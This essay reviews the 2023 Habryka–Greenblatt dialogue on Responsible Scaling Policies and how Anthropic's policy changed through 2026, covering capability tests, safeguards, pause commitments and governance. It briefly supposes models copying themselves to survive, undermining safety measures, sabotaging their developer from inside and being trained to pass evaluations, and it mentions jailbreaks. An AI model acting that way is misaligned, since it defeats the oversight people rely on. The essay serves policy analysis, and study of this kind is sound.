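# Do Responsible Scaling Policies have teeth? The 2023 Habryka–Greenblatt dialogue and the record since

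## What is a Responsible Scaling Policy, and what did the first one promise?

On 29 October 2023, Oliver Habryka and Ryan Greenblatt published *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a dialogue on the online forum LessWrong about whether Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs) are good or bad. In an RSP, an AI company sets out which AI capabilities it can handle safely and when it would hold back. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, and Greenblatt is a researcher at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Habryka complained that the only real RSP had no teeth. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had adopted it about six weeks earlier. Greenblatt thought it worth having companies write such policies down anyway, because people would then have something definite to argue with. A commitment has teeth if its terms are definite, if it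 can require the company to give something up, and if someone can enforce it.

### Why tie scaling to tests?

"Scaling" here means making AI models more capable. The most familiar way is to use more computing power ("compute") in training, but Anthropic's definition also includes better algorithms. ARC Evals, the nonprofit that developed the RSP idea and is now called METR, also counted better tools, prompting and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). A company doesn't know in advance at what point a more capable model becomes dangerous. In September 2023 Anthropic judged that Claude 2, its model at the time, had not reached that point. It could not tell how much more scaling it would take to get there, and it saw a real risk that the next generation of models would reach it.

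In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023, ARC Evals (now METR) argued that people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry could accept the same rule: test models for specific dangerous abilities, stop if the abilities appear before the protections are ready, and otherwise continue. The two sides would not have to agree on how likely the danger is. But the rule depends on the tests. ARC Evals added the condition "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" in brackets, and conceded that nobody could yet be sure of building tests that catch early warnings without constant false alarms.

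One of its examples is a language model that could walk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. The developer would need restrictions reliable enough that no user could get this help, and security strong enough that no malicious actor could steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run a copy without the restrictions. A developer that could not manage the restrictions should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If its security fell short, it should protect the weights as well as it can and build no more models with such abilities until the security is strong enough. The rule has to cover training as well as release because a thief can take a model that the company has never sold.

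ARC Evals defined an RSP as a policy that specifies "what level of AI capabilities an AI developer is prepared to handle safely" with its current protective measures, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling until those measures improve. Habryka objected to both the name and the definition. According to ARC Evals, a good RSP states which observations would indicate that further scaling is unsafe, which protections current models need, how the developer will test for danger, and whether it is prepared to pause. It also gives outsiders some way to check whether the developer kept its promises.

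METR's post presents RSPs as a first step that worried companies could take by themselves, not as a replacement for law, and says that METR expects voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI". ARC Evals added that passage only on 26 October, three days before the dialogue appeared, after readers worried that the post would seem to recommend RSPs in place of regulation. The forum post *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices* has the September wording, which lacks this warning and describes RSPs as "one of the most promising paths forward". ARC Evals had probably not changed its mind in between, since both versions express the hope that voluntary policies would serve as a trial run for regulation. Paul Christiano, who supplied much of the idea's content, had also written on 24 October, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), that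 voluntary RSPs were no substitute for regulation.

### What version 1.0 promised

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). Neither of its main rivals had one in force when the dialogue appeared. Three days earlier, OpenAI (2023) had written that it was still developing its "Preparedness Framework", and it released a beta version on 18 December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, when Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) published *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*.

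Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023. Later versions have replaced it, but Habryka and Greenblatt were arguing about this one. It covers only catastrophes, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic had in mind both people misusing a model and models acting and spreading on their own.

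The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Each level pairs a degree of dangerous capability with a set of safeguards. An "ASL-3 model" means a model whose capabilities require ASL-3 safeguards.

| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that poses a risk of catastrophe (a 2018 language model, a chess program) | None |
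| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous ability, but too unreliable to be useful or no better than a search engine (Claude 2) | Security against opportunistic attackers; usage rules; training to refuse harmful requests; tests for signs of ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to beat; release only after expert testers fail to extract dangerous help |
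| ASL-4 | Left for later | Left for later |

The ASL-3 line matters most because it was the next one Anthropic expected to cross. A model counts as ASL-3 if it has either of the abilities in the table, or could gain one through further work costing less than 1% of what its training cost. Anthropic therefore could not rely on a model's refusals to keep it at ASL-2, because someone who stole the model could almost certainly remove them by fine-tuning for less than that amount.

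Anthropic set a numerical test for the autonomy half of the threshold. It listed five sample tasks that should each take a human expert two to eight hours, such as setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's own programming interface to steal customers' access keys, or writing a worm that spreads to undefended computers. A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten tries, and it reaches the threshold if it passes half of the tasks (three of the five). Anthropic called the tasks placeholders and expected to change them. The misuse half had no numerical test and rested on the company's judgement. The model had to raise the risk "substantially" over what search engines and textbooks already allow, and Anthropic was still working out with biosecurity experts what that would mean in practice.

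Anthropic promised two sets of safeguards for ASL-3 models, with different deadlines. Before training such a model, it would improve its security enough that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights and states could not do so without significant expense. Its definition of non-state attackers excluded about ten groups with state-level resources or backing. Before deploying the model, even internally, it would have world-class experts spend "many dozens of hours" per topic trying to get anything out of it that significantly enables a catastrophe, and it would deploy the model only if they failed. In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic (2023) contrasted this with a promise only to carry out such testing. It also promised to monitor automatically for misuse, keep records of the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, and promptly fix any newly found way around the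 safeguards.

To detect when a model was getting close to dangerous capabilities, Anthropic would test it during training each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that a model of the same ability would have needed without any improvement in training methods. Anthropic aimed for its tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If the trigger is at 1 and the danger is at 6, a model just short of 1 at one test would be tested again just short of 4, which still leaves a 1.5-fold margin. A year later, however, Anthropic conceded that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin.

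### The pause clause, and who could change it

Anyone who read all of version 1.0 in 2023 had good grounds to take the pause as a promise. Its best-known sentence states the commitment indirectly, saying that following the ASL scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" or delay the release of new models whenever scaling outruns the company's ability to comply with the safety rules. The announcement similarly says that the scheme "implicitly requires" a temporary pause. But the policy's list of commitments explicitly includes pausing training before a model's capability outstrips the security measures in place, and Anthropic also undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

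Anthropic could change the policy, however. Its board of directors had to approve changes after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic had to publish them before they took effect. The Trust is a body of five people with no financial stake in the company, whose job is to hold it to its mission. Version 1.0 required only that the Trust be consulted, though Greenblatt tentatively thought it had to approve changes. The Trust's real power was indirect. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it could elect and remove some of the directors and would choose a majority of the board within four years, though a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change its powers without its consent.

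The policy also included an exception for emergencies. If, for example, a rogue state were scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it, Anthropic could envisage loosening its restrictions substantially. It would consult governments and explain its decision publicly as far as possible. ARC Evals had suggested a broader exception, under which a company might keep scaling if it judged the risk from other developers unacceptably high and had exhausted its other options, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

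A "Responsible Scaling Officer" on Anthropic's staff would make sure the company kept its commitments and report quarterly to the board and the Trust. The policy calls for outside reviews of the company's security from ASL-2 upwards, but external audits to verify the safeguards as a whole appear only in Anthropic's early sketch of ASL-4.

### A worked example

Suppose Anthropic is training a successor to Claude 2. Effective compute has grown fourfold, so it runs the autonomy tests, and the model passes three of the five tasks. The ASL-3 security measures are half built. Version 1.0 then required the following:

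1. Anthropic pauses training. Had the security been ready, it could have switched it on and carried on.
2. It investigates whether the model really is close to ASL-3 or the test was too cautious.
3. If the test was too cautious and the model is not close to ASL-3, Anthropic writes new tests, amends the policy through the board, and resumes.
4. If the model is close, training stays paused until the ASL-3 security is in place. Anthropic must also have written its definition of ASL-4 and the tests for it, because it counts any training past this point as training an ASL-3 model.
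5. If the model has already gone past the ASL-3 line, Anthropic locks down access to the weights at once. The chief executive and the head of information security meet with others to decide whether the danger is great enough to delete them, and the company then revises the policy so that the same thing does not happen again.

Even after resuming training, Anthropic could not release the model until the model had withstood the expert attacks and Anthropic had put the other deployment measures in place.

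The terms are quite definite for a voluntary document, and step 4 could be expensive. The leeway is mostly in steps 2 and 3. Anthropic itself decides whether its test was too cautious, and it has a strong incentive to decide that it was while a training run is stalled. The main check is that it must take the change to its board and publish it. The policy also sets no minimum length for the pause. It was meant to encourage companies to finish their security work in time, and a company that does so never has to stop.

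### What Anthropic left for later

Version 1.0 has almost no rules for ASL-4. Anthropic thought it was too early to write them and offered a guess, which it expected to differ greatly from the final version. Under this guess, an ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in a field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, it might be able to copy itself and survive in the real world until people made a focused effort to stop it, or its weights might massively boost a malicious AI programme. Stealing the weights should be prohibitively costly even for a state with the help of many employees and the model itself, and Anthropic would need an "affirmative case" that the model will not try to undermine its safety measures. Anthropic acknowledged that some of these safeguards would require new research.

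Instead of rules for ASL-4, the policy set a deadline, an arrangement that Greenblatt, and then Habryka, called an IOU. Anthropic had to deliver before it first trained an ASL-3 model, which it defined as continuing to train a model after it had triggered the ASL-3 tests. What Anthropic had to deliver is less clear. In the announcement, it promised to write the ASL-4 "measures", meaning the safeguards, before reaching ASL-3. In the policy, it specifically committed to defining the ASL-4 capabilities and the tests that would give warning of them. On that narrower reading, Anthropic could meet the deadline without having said how it would make an ASL-4 model safe. The safeguards would be due only when a model began to show ASL-4 warning signs, and Anthropic would then have to pause training until they were in place.

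## What did Habryka and Greenblatt disagree about?

Habryka and Greenblatt disagreed mostly about what would happen if Anthropic didn't write its ASL-4 rules, and in particular whether anyone who objected would still have much influence by then. They agreed on more than their opening positions suggest. Both put the chance that Anthropic would write the rules at roughly 60%, thought "Responsible Scaling Policy" was a bad name, and wanted AI companies to write down when they would stop. *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* records a live conversation that ended hurriedly, so some of its arguments are only sketched. Greenblatt also cautioned that he didn't mainly work on policy and might change his mind a lot if he did.

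### The name and the definition

Habryka was wary of people redefining terms in AI safety, which he thought had already happened to "AI alignment". He thought the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" falsely implied that how responsible a company is depends mainly on how fast it scales, that scaling responsibly is clearly possible, and that an AI company should keep scaling by default. He quoted James Payor, who had written on Twitter that "AGI Scaling Policy" would be more honest. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) Payor suspected that the presumptions in the name were deliberate and meant to make a halt harder to coordinate.

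Habryka objected to METR's definition of an RSP, which said that an RSP specifies what level of capabilities a developer "is prepared to handle safely". He replied that a company can only say what it thinks it can handle, because what it can actually handle is a fact about the world. He also found the definition so loose that it nearly covered a research paper on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute.

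Greenblatt accepted most of this and suggested adding the word "claim", so that an RSP would state what a developer claims it can handle. His main argument for RSPs depends on that reading. Once a company has made a definite claim in public, other people can argue that the claim is wrong or that the safeguards are too weak. He agreed that the name was misleading but didn't think it did much harm, though he said he might be underestimating the importance of names. Habryka expected most people to take away little more than that "these people say they are being responsible". Habryka was right about the definition, and Greenblatt's correction fixes it without any drawback. Neither had evidence about how much the name would mislead people.

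Habryka also worried that people defending RSPs kept confusing the only real one at the time, Anthropic's, with an ideal one that people at ARC Evals (now METR) seemed to have in mind. He agreed that something like the ideal could be great, but said the real one didn't have any teeth. Greenblatt didn't dispute that Anthropic had postponed the hardest part. He called its policy basically an IOU "on the most important questions" and thought this was "probably ok-ish", so his defence depended partly on what Anthropic would write later.

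### A forecast or a promise?

A company can publish a document that accurately describes what it expects to do, or one that commits it to doing certain things. Habryka thought that RSPs confused the two, and that this would push companies to say very little. In his view, a company that can't say it won't scale and later change its mind has good reason not to commit to anything real. The policy then fails as a description too, because it omits how the company's leaders really see the trade-offs. He guessed that this was why Anthropic's IOU covered the most crucial decisions.

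Suppose a company's leaders expect to pause at some capability threshold unless a rival is close behind. In an honest forecast, they would mention the rival. If they had to make a promise instead, including that exception would make it much weaker, but leaving it out would mean making a promise they already think they may well break. The easiest course is to write nothing about that threshold yet.

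Greenblatt agreed that the two kinds of document differ, but he thought it was mostly good that a published policy is hard to change, since this makes it harder for a company to weaken its safety rules. He also thought one policy could contain both kinds of statement. Anthropic's contained a tentative guess about ASL-4 and firmer rules elsewhere. This is a good answer to the worry that a single document can't serve both purposes, but it does less to address the incentive Habryka described, because the company chooses which parts are firm and will be tempted to leave the burdensome parts tentative.

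Greenblatt also wanted a written policy to give employees something to point to when they object internally or blow the whistle, and to get more people thinking concretely about the current plan. Habryka was "pretty sold" on companies keeping an up-to-date document about their scaling and safety plans, but he was more interested in frank interviews with Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president. He wanted someone to ask them why they were building a technology that they thought had a decent chance of killing everyone. Greenblatt wanted such interviews too.

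Habryka proposed the "conditional pause commitment" as an alternative to RSPs. A company would say when it would stop scaling, or stop other attempts to develop AGI, and when it would resume. Outsiders could then criticise those conditions. Greenblatt thought this was a better term and a better concept, and "basically what RSPs are trying to be". His one reservation was that the phrase leaves out countermeasures. Whether a company should stop at a given level of capability depends on which protections it already has. Under version 1.0 of Anthropic's RSP, for example, the company would pause at ASL-3 only if its security wasn't ready.

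Habryka hoped the new term would also avoid the question of whether the document was a forecast or a promise, but it doesn't seem to. A company that says when it will stop is still either predicting or promising, and if it is promising, it has the same reason as before to promise little.

### The IOU and the 60% forecast

Greenblatt then asked how likely Anthropic was to make good on the IOU by fleshing out its ASL-4 tests and safeguards before a model triggered ASL-3. He also considered the case in which no model triggered ASL-3 within two years, and gave a number only for that case. He said there was maybe a 60% chance that Anthropic would have ASL-4 evaluations and "some specific-sounding-to-me ASL-4 interventions" within those two years. Habryka roughly agreed with the probability.

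The forecast covers the two years to the end of October 2025. It includes safeguards as well as tests, which is more than Anthropic had to produce on the narrower reading of version 1.0. Greenblatt is the judge of whether they are specific enough, because his wording is "specific-sounding-to-me". The 60% applies only if no model reached ASL-3 before the two years were up, even though version 1.0 tied Anthropic's deadline to a model reaching ASL-3.

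Habryka and Greenblatt drew different lessons from the same number. Habryka focused on the other 40%, the case in which the promised rules never arrive. By then, he feared, the RSP would have persuaded many people "to get off of Anthropic's back about building really dangerous AI" and won the company the support of leading people in AI safety. Greenblatt was also pretty worried about weak policies and IOUs that companies never honour, but he thought the risk was considerably higher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind than at Anthropic.

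Anthropic's governance had made Habryka less trusting. He complained that Anthropic had mentioned the shareholders' power to override the Long-Term Benefit Trust in one sentence at the end of a paragraph, and hadn't said how large a supermajority they would need. Without the number, he said, the commitment "doesn't really have much teeth". The Trust might still have mattered a great deal if the required supermajority was very high, but an outsider couldn't tell.

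### Who would still be able to object?

Greenblatt responded to the 40% by saying that people should keep pressing Anthropic until it had better ASL-4 tests and commitments, and should withhold full endorsement until then. He also wanted the other companies to adopt similar policies, even ones he would consider wildly unsafe, because people could at least argue about a concrete policy.

Habryka doubted that withholding endorsement would work for long. He said most people working in AI safety were already employees of companies trying to build AGI, though he gave no figures, and he expected their share of influence to grow. As more careers and reputations came to depend on getting along with the companies, fewer people would be able to object when it became clear that a policy wasn't serious. He felt he had only a few years before his own ability to withdraw support was "basically fully eroded".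 So he wanted to object right away, before the companies were due to deliver what they had promised.

Greenblatt asked Habryka why he wouldn't simply say "I'm waiting for ASL-4 standards and evaluations." Habryka answered that he could, but that the opinions that counted would increasingly be those of people who weren't withholding anything. Greenblatt didn't really rebut this. He found it scary that so many safety researchers worked at the companies, thought Habryka would probably lose influence for various reasons, and wasn't sure what Habryka should do about it.

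Greenblatt suggested that employees write down the conditions under which they would loudly quit, privately if necessary but preferably shared with like-minded colleagues. Otherwise they might stay too long, telling themselves that they would lose their influence by leaving or that the company had promised to improve. Habryka liked the idea. Like a company's commitment to pause under certain conditions, it only works if people decide on the conditions before they are under pressure.

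At the end of the conversation, Greenblatt named the people he expected to hold Anthropic to account: the Trust, people at ARC Evals, and various employees who seemed sincerely interested in a good RSP. This list isn't very strong. The Trust and the employees are part of the organisation they would have to restrain, and version 1.0 of the policy gave the Trust only a right to be consulted on changes. ARC Evals was outside the company, but the policy gave it no enforcement power. These people might well care and speak up, and some might have influence in practice, but Greenblatt didn't explain how they could make the company comply if it had decided not to.

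The two also argued about whether tests can show whether a model is dangerous or safe. Habryka expected companies, with billions or even trillions of dollars at stake, to train their models to pass whatever test they were set, so passing would be weak evidence of safety. Greenblatt thought reasonably good tests for the arrival of dangerous capabilities should be possible. He agreed that deciding when a company could safely go ahead was much harder, but they ran out of time before settling how much harder.

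### Where regulation comes in

The dialogue hardly mentions regulation, although much of the surrounding debate was about whether RSPs help or hinder it. Greenblatt did say near the start that he agreed with most of Paul Christiano's post on RSPs and regulation, published five days earlier, so that post is the best guide to his views on the subject.

Christiano didn't want voluntary RSPs to replace regulation, because some companies would probably not adopt them, those that did would probably lack adequate oversight, and the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. But he argued that RSPs would make effective regulation more likely. Regulators could use what companies already did to inform or justify a rule, companies would gain experience with procedures that a law might require, and the idea that AI development may need serious precautions would gain legitimacy.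 He said he wasn't an expert on policy and was basing this political prediction partly on his impression of what people with more experience believed. He also said he would have significant reservations about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder.

He also thought that a global, durable and well-enforced pause, covering hardware as well as training, would reduce the risk further than RSPs could. But he considered it politically difficult and costly, and didn't want it to be the only option. He thought a very good, well-implemented RSP might cut the risk perhaps tenfold, but admitted that this could still leave a 1% risk of extinction, which people could reasonably refuse to call "responsible". He welcomed the concrete tests in Anthropic's policy but wanted more detail on ASL-4. He also wanted independent oversight of changes to the policy, because he considered approval by the company's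 own board only "much better than nothing".

Greenblatt was somewhat more pessimistic. He started from a higher estimate of the risk, so he didn't think RSPs would bring it down to 1%, and he thought a fivefold reduction more plausible than a tenfold one. He also thought it quite unlikely that within five years researchers would understand a model's internal workings well enough to show that it was safe. A policy that required such proof would therefore be close to a ban. A company that adopts such strict-sounding terms may be committing itself to a very long pause, or it may rewrite the terms when the time comes.

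LessWrong's index *Responsible Scaling Policies* lists many posts from the fortnight before the dialogue. In one, on 14 October, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who had helped to draft its policy, argued that RSPs were pauses done right. He said that anyone who wants a pause should be able to say what would end it, and can ask companies and then governments to adopt that condition. He wanted RSPs to leave an explicit gap where the safety tests for the most dangerous models would go, because nobody yet knew how to write those tests and because companies give up future profits more readily than present ones. Habryka pointed to much the same gap, which Hubinger considered honest.

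Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards, took the opposite view on 25 October. He thought a company should first state how much risk is acceptable, as a probability of a given amount of harm, and then show that its risk is below that level. RSPs skipped this step and started with capabilities. He expected companies to lobby for a weak version, and policymakers to have trouble telling it from a strong one because neither quantified the risk. If he was right, Christiano's mechanism could backfire, with legislators copying the weak policies that already existed.

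In *We're Not Ready*, published on 27 October 2023, Holden Karnofsky wrote that the world was far from ready even for early versions of models that could cause a catastrophe. He worried that calls for an immediate pause might lead only to a partial one, such as rules that applied only in some countries, and he favoured RSPs as a compromise that people with different views of the risk could support. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

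### Greenblatt's later comment

A later review under the dialogue is almost certainly Greenblatt's. The writer roughly stands by "my perspective in this dialogue" and recalls "trying to argue for the optimistic case", which fits him and not Habryka. The review dates from after June 2024, when *Responsible Scaling Policies*, the same index page, still listed no reviews of the dialogue. He probably wrote it for LessWrong's review of posts from 2023, whose results came out in February 2025.

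By then Greenblatt felt somewhat more cynical. He wished he had said that AI companies probably won't pause unilaterally, so the hope for voluntary RSPs has to be that they build consensus or motivate companies to develop countermeasures. He didn't consider this a reversal, because he wouldn't have fully disagreed with it in 2023. Still, readers of his side of the dialogue could easily have thought that a good enough policy, with enough pressure behind it, might stop a company.

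Greenblatt had also come to doubt that companies would commit in advance to specific tests that they couldn't game, which moved him closer to Habryka. He thought they could instead promise to have a third party review the available evidence, including the company's safety report and all its relevant internal information. The reviewer would then tell the public how large the risk was and whether the company was holding back important information. Such a promise is harder to cheat on because the reviewer doesn't have to rely on one test that the company has had years to prepare for. Greenblatt had also become more interested in work other than commitments, such as gathering evidence of risk that might convince other people, or making safety improvements that are worth making even if they fall well short of making a model safe.

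### What "teeth" would require

Habryka used the word "teeth" about both Anthropic's RSP and the Trust, but neither he nor Greenblatt defined the word. We can draw three questions from their arguments to ask about any such commitment.

Habryka's complaint about the missing supermajority figure is that the commitment is too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company has kept it. Part of his complaint about the IOU is the same. A commitment can be definite without a numerical test. Greenblatt's outside review would be definite enough if the company said who the reviewer was, what they could see and when they would publish, even though nobody could predict the review's conclusions.

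One test of the policy is whether it can make the company give up something it would otherwise have kept. Anthropic could avoid a pause at ASL-3 by finishing its security work early, but it would have to spend resources on that work, and Christiano saw creating urgency about it as one of the policy's benefits. ASL-4 is a harder case because some of the safeguards would need new research. A company might be willing to pay for them but unable to produce them, and would then have to choose between stopping and changing the policy. This is why the IOU mattered so much to Habryka.

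To make the company comply, people outside its management would need to know that it was breaking its commitment and have some way to stop or penalize it. Habryka worried about losing the people who would complain, while Greenblatt hoped that the Trust, ARC Evals and the staff would be enough. The reviewer he later proposed would have the information and could tell the public, but couldn't halt a training run. Christiano had looked to the law for that kind of power.

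## What happened to Anthropic's promises?

Anthropic carried out the part of its 2023 policy that it had specified in detail, putting ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025. It never specified the safeguards for ASL-4. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, but it still delayed its next model in November 2026.

### Did Anthropic write its ASL-4 rules in time?

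Version 2.0 of the policy, effective 15 October 2024, redefined "ASL" as a set of safeguards rather than a class of models, and named "capability thresholds" at which Anthropic would need a stronger set. Anthropic also stopped writing its tests in advance. Its staff now had to argue that a model was well short of each threshold, and if they couldn't, the company would treat the model as having crossed it. The autonomy test of version 1.0, which could have triggered ASL-3 by itself, became a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it no longer thought this level of autonomy called for ASL-3 safeguards, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

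This made the policy less definite, because outsiders can more easily check a count of passed tasks than judge whether an argument is good enough. But the burden of proof now lay with the company. This mattered on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards without having determined that the model needed them. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it had built classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. So the ASL-3 rules made Anthropic do expensive work, though Anthropic later called the cost reasonable.

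The ASL-4 promise fared worse. In version 2.1 of its policy, on 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. It argued that dangerous capabilities don't fall into neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The original commitment was no longer in force when Anthropic released Opus 4 seven weeks later.

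By then Anthropic had written part of what it had promised. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version in force that day, has two thresholds at which the company expected to need ASL-4 safeguards. A model would cross the first if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the second if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic left the safeguards to "a future update". For the AI progress threshold, it wrote that the model's weights would at least have to be safe from theft by states, and that it expected to need a written case that it had dealt with the risks from models pursuing their own goals. Under a new, later deadline that it set itself, Anthropic had to describe the safeguards before training or deploying any model that reached the relevant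 threshold.

When a journalist wrote that Anthropic had released an ASL-3 model without defining ASL-4, Hubinger called this false. He pointed to two thresholds in the policy, the weapons threshold and a lower research threshold, and said that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 for both before releasing it. The lower research threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It required only ASL-3 security and a similar written case, but a model that falls short of it is presumably also too weak to speed up AI progress dramatically. So Hubinger has a good answer on the narrower reading of version 1.0, which required only definitions and tests, although the tests were in a separate document about the model and not in the policy. But in the 2023 announcement Anthropic had promised ASL-4 "measures", and there were hardly any apart from the line about theft by states.

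Greenblatt's 60% forecast in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* applied only if no model reached ASL-3 within two years. Anthropic switched on ASL-3 safeguards after less than 19 months, so the forecast lapsed and was neither right nor wrong. Anthropic never confirmed that Opus 4 needed those safeguards, however, so one could argue that the forecast still counts. If it does, it probably failed, because version 2.2 was still in force when the two years ended, and the "specific-sounding" ASL-4 safeguards he predicted would be hard to find in it. Greenblatt also asked whether Anthropic would write both the tests and the safeguards before a model triggered ASL-3. It did not write the safeguards by then.

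### Who counts as an insider?

Version 2.2 took effect eight days before the release of Opus 4 and narrowed the list of people from whom ASL-3 security had to protect model weights. The policy had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A revised footnote extended the exclusion to all "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

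Anthropic called this a minor revision. It reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people gaining access to a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) than through theft. It also reasoned that few employees would be able to steal the weights. For models that automate research, it was mainly worried about the model sabotaging the company from inside.

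The day after the release, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* that Anthropic had "quietly weakened" its requirements and that lowering the bar at the last minute "isn't how safety policies are supposed to work". He suspected that the exception covered a large share of the technical staff. If so, it could also weaken the protection against outsiders, since criminal gangs typically get in by hacking an employee's account. ASL-3 security also had to suffice for every model below the next threshold, including models that could do a junior researcher's job and would be well worth stealing.

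He also thought the timing suggested that Anthropic had been breaking its own rule until it changed the rule. He listed innocent explanations too, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep up, and he thought most other companies had worse policies. The timing doesn't prove a breach, but his point about research models is strong, because Anthropic's reasoning about jailbreaks applies to weapons and does little to show that nobody would want to steal an automated researcher.

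### What version 3.0 did to the pause

The commitment to pause lasted until 2026. Under version 2.2, if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause until that security was in place. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, has a separate appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. The table gives the appendix's terms as of version 3.4. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

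| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay until it does |
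| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| Competitors are close, and at least one of them can't show that it is safe | No promise to delay |

Anthropic doesn't list the last situation, but it follows from the others. People worried about an AI race mostly have this situation in mind. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. In April, version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it chooses, which any company could say without a policy.

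The rewrite also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. At the automated-research threshold, it recommends that a developer be able to argue strongly that not even a leading state could cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing its models, that none of its own employees could, including the chief executive, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. At the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to finish some unconventional "moonshot" security projects, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, assess its models' alignment systematically, and become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It could do all of this and still fall short of its own recommendations, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

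Anthropic said openly that its tests had been less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. By the time slower laboratory studies were finished, there were more powerful models. Without clearer evidence, Anthropic had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act, at a time when US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also doubted that one company could meet the higher standards alone, and cited a report from the think tank RAND that describes security against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible". It argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It could have written ASL-4 rules that were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat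 their purpose.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

In version 2.2, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In the current version, Anthropic acknowledges that the old commitment applied whether or not other developers did the same, and that the new one doesn't. Anyone who relied on the old commitment has a fair complaint.

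In Anthropic's defence, it had always said that the policy would change, and every version let the board change it. It published the new text with an explanation. It also made the change before reaching the situation it was worried about, in which it would have had to stop while others continued. It therefore never trained a model that its rules at the time required it to hold back for that reason.

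This defence shows that Anthropic followed its procedure, but does less to explain why the promise had to go. Anthropic writes that it recognised from the start that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. The 2023 policy already required it to pause in that situation, except in an extreme emergency, and the new version makes something like that exception the normal case. By 2026, the situation had changed mainly in that governments hadn't stepped in and Anthropic was no longer willing to promise to stop without them. Habryka had guessed in 2023 that companies would avoid real commitments for fear of having to take them back, as Anthropic did with this one.

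A commenter, probably Greenblatt, had anticipated this in the discussion of the insider rule. He mostly agreed that the policy was toothless, and expected that if Anthropic couldn't meet its own standard, its leaders would do what they thought best, perhaps by openly loosening the policy and pointing to other companies' weaker precautions. He still hoped for transparency commitments "with some teeth", which wouldn't stop Anthropic but might make the size of the risk widely known.

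Version 3.0 did add commitments of that sort. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering its public models and its riskiest internal ones. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk, and acknowledge when a model is dangerous, even if competitors' models are equally dangerous. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve the report. If they rely heavily on the argument that others would create the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too, which goes beyond the Trust's 2023 right to be consulted. Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted the report so heavily that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. Since version 3.2, the Trust can also demand a review.

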